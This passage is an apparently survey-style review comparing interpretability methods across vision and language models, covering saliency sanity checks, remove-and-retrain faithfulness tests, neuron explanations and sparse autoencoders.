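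Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Such a map can outline a bird convincingly without showing why the network labeled the image a bird.

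The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird stayed visible in the map after they randomised several layers, because the formula multiplies by the picture. The ranking of pixels by size of score, ignoring plus and minus signs, also stayed similar. But when the ranking included the signs, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising layers.

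*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts the principle of the test but finds that its outcome depends on the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed too.

Two retests on text, both from 2021, gave different results. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised a BERT model that classified film-review sentences. The integrated gradients scores changed at once, and they concluded that the findings from images do not transfer directly to text. They argue that an embedding, unlike an image, has no outline to show through in the scores, and that adding up its positive and negative scores cancels most of what multiplying by the input contributes. But they compared the scores for images by visual structure and those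 for text by signed values. Signed rank correlation was close to zero for both, so much of the difference between images and text comes from the choice of measure.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues found in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) that gradient scores on text fail the test. They took the 25% of tokens with the highest scores and measured their overlap with the top tokens from two other models. One was a retrained copy that made almost the same predictions. The other kept the pretrained encoder but had random classification layers. The table gives averages over four models and four datasets. SHAP, the only method listed that doesn't use gradients, hides tokens in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

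| Importance score | Overlap with retrained copy | Overlap with untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The first column should be much higher than the second, but the difference is clear only for SHAP. Zafar and colleagues used the length of the gradient vector, which ignores signs, and did not randomize the encoder. Both choices probably raised the overlap with the untrained classifier. Ignoring signs may have had the larger effect, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues saw large changes even when they randomized only the output layer.

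Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens may help. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP scores differed more between trained and untrained models for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 cases, though integrated gradients did not show the same advantage. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

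### Removing the important pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels in every training and test picture by importance, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trained new networks on the altered pictures. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall further than when the same number of random pixels are replaced.

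Retraining matters because the original network was not trained on altered pictures. When 90% of pixels were replaced at random, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such pictures still reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the mismatch with the original training data, not from lost information.

| How the researchers chose 90% of the pixels to remove | Accuracy after retraining |
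|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (with gradients) | 11.1% |
| VarGrad (with gradients) | 10.4% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both calculate the scores for 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Squaring alone, which amounts to ignoring the sign, lifted the three basic scores slightly above chance.

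A method's ROAR score may depend partly on the shape of its maps. The two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a network can often predict from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as the best methods on CIFAR-10.

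### When two words carry the same information

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by replacing important tokens with a mask token, which marks a gap. They noted that redundant cues could make a faithful score look unfaithful.

A model might rely on "great" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", which has ten tokens counting the full stops. Plain ROAR ranks the tokens only once, so the second token it masks may hardly matter.

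| Tokens masked | Plain ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The movie is (gap). I really liked it. | The movie is (gap). I really liked it. |
| 2 | The (gap) is (gap). I really liked it. | The movie is (gap). I really (gap) it. |

Under plain ROAR, the retrained model can still learn the sentiment from "liked" after "great" is masked, so accuracy stays high and the score seems unfaithful. *Recursive ROAR* recalculates the scores on the retrained model after each round of masking. That model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful score now ranks it first and the next round masks it. Madsen and colleagues masked a tenth of the tokens per round, so some redundancy could remain.

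They summarised each test as

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

where each curve shows performance as more tokens are masked. If performance averaged 80% with random masking and 65% with the score's masking, and was 50% with everything masked, faithfulness would be 15/30, or 50%. Zero means no better than random.

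The table covers RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older design that reads tokens in sequence. The LSTM's attention weights, which set how much each token counts towards the answer, are another importance score.

| Task | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
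| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles (bAbI-2) | 75.4% | 66.3% | 34.6% | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| Harder puzzles (bAbI-3) | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No score was best for every task and model. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computing as plain gradients. On RoBERTa, it did better than plain gradients on film reviews and sentence pairs but worse on hospital records and puzzles. On sentence pairs, it was the most faithful score for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Attention did well on most tasks, contrary to several earlier studies.

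The hospital records are more than 2,000 tokens long and contain a lot of repetition, which shows that redundancy is a practical problem. On the diabetes task, the gradient score appeared faithful only under the recursive test.

Recursive ROAR can still underrate an importance score because the researchers calculate importance for the correct label. If they mask "bad" in negative reviews, the reviews that still contain "bad" are mostly positive, so the retrained model can learn to treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review.

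### Training a model to expect gaps

Retraining also means testing a series of new models instead of the one people use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoided this by changing how they fine-tuned RoBERTa. Half of each training batch was ordinary text, and the other half had anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked. The model kept its ordinary accuracy on 16 datasets, and masked text was no longer unlike its training data. They could then mask tokens and recalculate the scores as before, without retraining.

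| Importance score for RoBERTa | Film sentences: recursive ROAR | Film sentences: new method | Puzzles (bAbI-2): recursive ROAR | Puzzles (bAbI-2): new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring sign | 32.9% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |
| Mask one token at a time, ignoring sign | not tested | 54.9% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Mask one token at a time, with sign | not tested | 171.3% | not tested | 136.0% |

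Scores that keep the sign can exceed 100% because using them removes only the tokens that favour the right answer. This can push the model into the wrong answer and lower its performance below the level with everything masked.

On the puzzles, integrated gradients had trailed plain gradients by 16 points under recursive ROAR, but the two scored about the same under the new method. Some of the apparent dependence on task may come from retraining, but the model changed along with the test, which could also explain the difference. The new method also relies on RoBERTa's pretraining, which already included masked tokens, so it does not apply directly to chatbots.

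### Scores for generative models

Masking is a particular problem for chatbots. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma, a small Google model, on film-review sentences. Masking important tokens made at least 93% of the texts abnormally improbable to the instruction-tuned version, compared with under 1% for the version fine-tuned on the task.

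They therefore had a second language model rewrite the tokens scored as important to change Gemma's answer. A more faithful score should require fewer rewritten tokens. For the fine-tuned version, changing the answer required rewriting an average of 33.5% of tokens with the gradient score and 44.6% with random scores. Integrated gradients (45.7%) and SHAP (44.1%) were no better than random, even though SHAP had passed the weight test on BERT-like models. On news articles, no score clearly beat random.

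Importance scores are harder to evaluate for long answers because each generated token has its own set. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, repeated their test at every fifth generated token and averaged the results. They also found that an earlier metric favored methods that gave high scores to everything. It kept each token with a probability equal to its importance score, so those methods kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores did better on the metric.

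Huang and Chan tested eight methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. When the supposedly important tokens stayed in, all eight beat random scores on average. When those tokens were removed, three did worse than random on one model and two on the other. Most methods had an advantage only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top tokens incorrectly.

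Part of a prompt's influence also passes through the model's own earlier words. For example, a number in the prompt might determine a reasoning step that then determines the answer. Scoring the answer against the prompt alone would miss most of the number's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores every generated token against all the tokens before it and links the scores into a graph. This method improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

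Large models have a kind of redundancy that recursion can't remove. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a model can produce plausible text from memory after the relevant passage is deleted. If it has memorized a person's biography, deleting the birthplace from the prompt may not change the output, even if the model had originally taken the birthplace from the prompt.

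### Redundancy, unnatural inputs or the metric?

Redundancy explains some failures of plain ROAR on text, as the hospital records show. But images are redundant too, since a network could still classify most ImageNet pictures from a random tenth of their pixels. Redundancy also does not explain why results varied by task after the recursive test had removed much of it.

Unnatural inputs also cause problems in both fields. The original ImageNet network lost nearly all its accuracy on them, and they make masking tests on instruction-tuned models hard to trust. ROAR's retraining removes most of this problem, so unnatural inputs can't be the main reason basic scores failed on images but often succeeded on text.

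Whether the scores keep their sign explains more of that contrast. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, while the text version of ROAR ignored the sign of its gradient-based scores. When the sign is ignored, the basic scores beat random on images too, though only slightly. The treatment of signs also accounts for much of the disagreement over randomised weights. A fairer comparison would run recursive ROAR on both images and text, using unsigned scores and transformers of similar size.

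The general warning carried over from images to text: importance scores can look plausible without showing what the model relied on. The rankings of particular methods are not comparable between the two fields, and even within text they depend on the task and model. A developer who wants to rely on such scores has to test them on the specific model and task.

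## Are neurons and learned features equally interpretable?

The last of the nine findings from vision is that some neurons respond to recognisable concepts. Some neurons in language models are as easy to describe, but most are not. Researchers have tested neurons in language and vision models in different ways, so it is still unclear which are harder to interpret. Many researchers now study features learned by *sparse autoencoders* instead, a method that became popular on language models before it spread to vision. These features often match recognisable concepts better than neurons do, but the scores used to judge them have serious faults.

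### Matching a neuron to a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied one procedure to an image network and a text network. They describe each neuron by a logical formula built from simple concepts. The image network was a ResNet-18 that recognises types of place, and people had labelled the test pictures pixel by pixel with concepts such as "water". The formula for one neuron was

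(water OR river) AND NOT blue

To score a formula, they compare the pixels where the neuron is most active (the top 0.5% of its values) with the pixels where the formula is true:

overlap = (pixels where both hold) / (pixels where at least one holds)

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, 150 pixels show water, and 50 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 50/200, or 25%. If 60 of the water pixels where the neuron is inactive are blue, changing the formula from "water" to "water AND NOT blue" removes them, and the overlap rises to 50/140, or 36%. A program searches for formulas with high overlap by starting with single concepts and repeatedly extending the ten best candidates.

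With one concept per neuron, the average overlap was only 5.9%. With up to ten, it was 9.9%, so even long formulas describe these neurons loosely. Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", but its longer formula listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Researchers call the second kind *polysemantic*.

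The text network, based on an LSTM, judged whether sentence B follows from sentence A, contradicts it, or neither. Its concepts were the presence of particular words or parts of speech in either sentence, and the share of words the sentences had in common. One neuron was active mainly when sentence A contained "man" and sentence B did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". This is correct when A describes a man working with flowers and B describes women doing so, but it would be wrong when A is "A man is reading" and B is "Somebody is reading".

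### Why the result reversed on text

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas in the image network (a correlation of 0.31), but lower for such neurons in the text network (−0.60).

They attribute the difference to the choice of concepts. The image labels named objects, parts and scenes that matter for recognising a place. The concepts for the language task included single words and word overlap, which are too crude to settle whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that these concepts describe well is therefore probably relying on a shortcut, like the negation cue in MultiNLI. The negative correlation was also strongest when formulas were short, as one would expect if the simplest rules are the worst ones.

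This account is persuasive, but the two networks also had different architectures, and Mu and Andreas counted a text neuron as active whenever its value was above zero. That rule is much looser than the top 0.5%, and loose rules can inflate the overlap. One text neuron scored 58.6%, far above most of the others shown, with a formula that roughly means "sentence A contains a noun, and sentence B lacks a few particular words". Very many sentence pairs fit that description, and Mu and Andreas called the neuron's role unclear.

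A better test would label the pictures with shallow cues, such as background texture, and the sentence pairs with deeper relations, such as whether both sentences describe the same event. If the correlations changed sign, the reversal would come from the concepts and not from text. For now, the reversal best fits the measurement explanation.

### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

Image models might become easier to interpret as networks and training datasets grow. A larger network has more neurons to share among its concepts, and earlier work had found that image models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine image models. A unit here is a neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that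 apply the same filter across the picture. Each person saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. They then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million pictures, but people did no better on models with more weights or more training pictures. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. People did worse on every model when the example pictures were replaced with synthetic ones, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The synthetic pictures were more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one.

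The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones.

More recent work on vision also found that better models are not easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), DINOv2 and SigLIP matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but scored about 8 points lower on "localizability", one of the study's measures of interpretability. Performance on three visual tasks did not predict interpretability. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations used only about six models, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

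The nearest evidence for language models is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023. It used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2's largest version. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate a neuron most, with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation.
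2. GPT-4 then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. Scores fell steeply as the explained model grew, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

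So size did not help in either field, but the tests differed too much to show that it harms only language models. A person can recognise that two pictures are alike without being able to say how, whereas GPT-4 has to put the likeness into words. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, so the falling scores may partly reflect GPT-4's limits. To compare the two fields, someone would need to run the same test on both. Zimmermann and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt, by showing people passages instead of pictures and asking which of two new passages activates the neuron more.

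### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both vision and language models have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, Korean text and web requests. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its representation instead of its own neuron.

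Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts, which it stores as

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three concepts are represented in two neurons as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. All three concepts change the first neuron's value, and two of them change the second's. Neither neuron therefore stands for anything recognisable, although each concept still has its own direction.

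A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard equations. For a representation x, the autoencoder computes a longer list of features f(x) and uses it to rebuild x:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W and the lists of numbers b. It minimises

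‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt representation. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each input from only a few of them.

In the small example, suppose every b is zero and each of three features takes the dot product of x with one of the three directions. For "car", the results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns them into 0, 1 and 0, so only the car feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. If a cat and a car appear together, x is (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car features are both 0.5, half what they should be. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur at once.

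Early results on language models were encouraging. A study of Pythia-70M found that autoencoder features were less polysemantic than directions from standard statistical methods, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) recount in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In an earlier study, from 2023, OpenAI researchers adjusted directions in one layer to make them easier to explain. The directions' average explanation score was 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. But the researchers had optimised the directions for this score, which biases the comparison in the directions' favour.

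Autoencoders can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a pipeline in which language models write and score explanations of the features. One scoring method tests how changing a feature affects the model's output, which made it possible to explain some features that earlier methods had missed.

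More recently, researchers have questioned whether autoencoders are needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace how the model computes its answers. This makes neurons more useful than many had thought, but a short list of neurons can still include some that respond to unrelated things.

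### Sparse autoencoders on images

The method worked on vision transformers with little change, using patches in place of tokens. Stevens and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CLIP and another on DINOv2, which was trained without captions. A CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, and again DINOv2 had no good match.

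The researchers attribute this difference to CLIP's training on captions, which favours the training-regime explanation. But they inspected only a handful of features by hand, and CLIP and DINOv2 differ in more than captions. Their tests of what features do are stronger. They reduced one feature, rebuilt the representation, added back what the autoencoder had failed to capture, and compared the model's outputs. Suppressing a feature for a bird's markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. Suppressing a "sand" feature removed the sand label from a model's map of a scene and left the other labels in place.

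Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, provide a count. ImageNet's labels belong to a hierarchy, in which several kinds of whale, for example, come under "whale". For each feature, they found the smallest group in the hierarchy that contains every label the feature responds to, then calculated

coverage = (labels the feature responds to) / (labels in that group)

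A feature's coverage is the share of labels in its ImageNet group that it responds to. In DINOv2, 479 autoencoder features had a coverage above 99%, compared with none of the original neurons and six of an equal number of random directions. Some covered whole groups, such as woodwind instruments or warships. This is good evidence that the autoencoder finds structure that single neurons don't show. But only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 features had coverage that high, and the measure doesn't apply to concepts outside ImageNet's hierarchy, such as colours or textures.

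### How many features are active at once?

Autoencoders seem to need many more active features for images than for text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues' *Prisma* (2025) reports that good autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have 12 to 74 active features per token, while those for CLIP have 500 or more per image patch at a similar quality of reconstruction. When the CLIP autoencoders were limited to 64 or 128 active features per patch, the features were still polysemantic.

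One possible reason is that a patch holds more information than a token. CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens.

| | GPT-2 Small | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token or patch | 12 to 74 | about 500 |
| Tokens or patches in a full input | 1,024 | about 50 |
| Active features in a full input | about 12,000 to 76,000 | about 25,000 |

The difference disappears when active features are counted over a full input. Joseph and colleagues make this comparison by dividing the figure for CLIP by 20, which gives 25 active features per patch. This adjustment is fair only if one picture is equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text. If the fair match were a 100-token description, the text would have 1,200 to 7,400 active features, while the picture would still have 25,000. Testing smaller patches should help show whether a patch has more active features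 simply because it covers more of the picture. If so, the number per patch should fall as patches shrink.

Joseph and colleagues also suggest that pictures may be inherently denser than text, that different kinds of patch may need different numbers of features, and that training methods borrowed from language may suit images poorly. A test by Chiaburu and colleagues gives some support to the last idea. They used a newer autoencoder design that picks features one at a time and stops at 100 per patch. It reconstructed the representations of three other vision models well, and its features scored about as well as those of an ordinary autoencoder with roughly 6,000 active. Because the models were different, this doesn't prove that 100 features per patch would be enough for CLIP, but it does suggest that the figure of 500 reflects the method as well as the images.

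### Can a program judge whether a feature is interpretable?

OpenAI's explain-and-predict score had no direct equivalent for autoencoder features in vision until September 2026, when Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it. They divide each picture into a four-by-four grid and have a vision-language model caption every square. One language model reads the captions and the feature's activations for five pictures and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the activations in ten more pictures, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. As on text, the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

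A small group of people did the same tasks as a check of the score against human judgement. Their scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 pictures. This is weak support for the score, because the survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

They then compared the score with standard metrics across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The metrics included how well the autoencoder rebuilds its input, how few features are active, how distinct the features' directions are, and how much the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. The new score did not correlate strongly with any of them. Only three pairs of standard metrics were strongly correlated with each other, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what was expected. A developer who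 picks an autoencoder by one of these metrics therefore can't assume that it will score well on the others.

This doesn't show which metric is right. The new score relies on captions, which lose visual detail. The explanations were mostly generic, and a low score may result from the captioner. Chiaburu and colleagues report average scores from 0.02 to 0.43 for vision models and cite an earlier result of about 0.15 for a language model. Comparing scores across the two fields would be a mistake, because different language models wrote the explanations and the vision scores also depended on a captioner.

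Such scores are well established for text, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a more basic problem with them. In a common test, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and has to say whether those tokens fit an explanation of a feature, which is active in some passages and inactive in others. The program that builds the test marks a fixed number of tokens in every inactive passage, usually more than in the active ones (3.6 on average against 1.9). Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number. On GPT-2 features, with active and inactive passages weighted equally, this rule was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations.

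The test thus contains a spurious correlation. The rule had to be given the fixed number, but a second rule that used only the marks still beat the language models on 500 new features, scoring 90.2% to their 84.4%. The language models had apparently not exploited the number of marks, and Chen did not show that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong. But a high score on such a test is poor evidence that the explanation is good. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and checking that the scorer does badly with a shuffled explanation. In text passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right explanation, and at 0.01 when it was given another feature's.

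The vision score would benefit from the same check. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, and the score fell to about zero, so the captions affect it. Shuffling the explanations would show whether the explanations do too. Chen also cites studies in which autoencoders scored nearly as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. Scores for learned features should have to pass a randomisation test, as Adebayo and colleagues required of importance scores.

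### Pictures and text inside one model

Researchers can look for the same concepts in pictures and text within one vision-language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder trained only on text to interpret picture tokens. A visual feature active on dogs might stand for dogs in general, one breed, or something the dogs are doing. The method avoids this ambiguity because text features already have labels.

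They trained only the model's connector. To the usual loss they added the error that the text autoencoder makes when it rebuilds a picture token's representation e:

loss = usual loss + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

The text features most active on a picture then matched its contents about three times as often. The researchers could also subtract the direction for a dog at the right patches and add the one for a cat, which made the model describe a cat where the picture showed a dog. This makes text features a useful tool for pictures, but it doesn't show that text and pictures share features naturally, because the training forces them to. Without the added loss, picture tokens gradually came to fit the text features in the later layers of Gemma models, but not in Llama 3.1.

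The result also depended on the vision encoder. With DINOv2 and a small Gemma model, the image patch that most strongly activated a concept lay on the right object 92.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for CLIP. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* had ranked CLIP above DINOv2 on localizability, but Kravets and colleagues read the features through a language model, so the two studies measured different things under similar names.

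In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared circuits instead of single features. They gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. In one task, the model counted the bananas in either a picture of objects or a written list. For each version, they found the smallest set of neurons and attention heads that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they disabled everything else. On average, the picture and text versions shared only 18% of these components.

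They then divided each circuit into the parts that process the data (the picture or the list), the question and the answer, and swapped each part between the two versions. Swapping the question and answer parts reduced performance only slightly, though these parts consisted mostly of different components in the two versions. Swapping the data parts left the circuit performing no better than with randomly chosen components. The model had therefore learned two quite different ways of processing the data, followed by two sets of components that do much the same job. This fits the universality hypothesis only if "analogous" circuits means circuits that do the same thing, whatever components they use. The difference in data processing supports the view that the form of the input matters.

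The circuits also help explain why these models do worse on pictures. Picture tokens come to resemble the matching text tokens only in later layers, after the model has passed much of their information on. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later representations back into earlier layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap with text. They chose whichever layers worked best, which may exaggerate the gain, but the same procedure usually improved accuracy on text less. Because the circuits for pictures and text overlap little, a developer who disables the components behind an unwanted behaviour on text may still see that behaviour when the request arrives as a picture.
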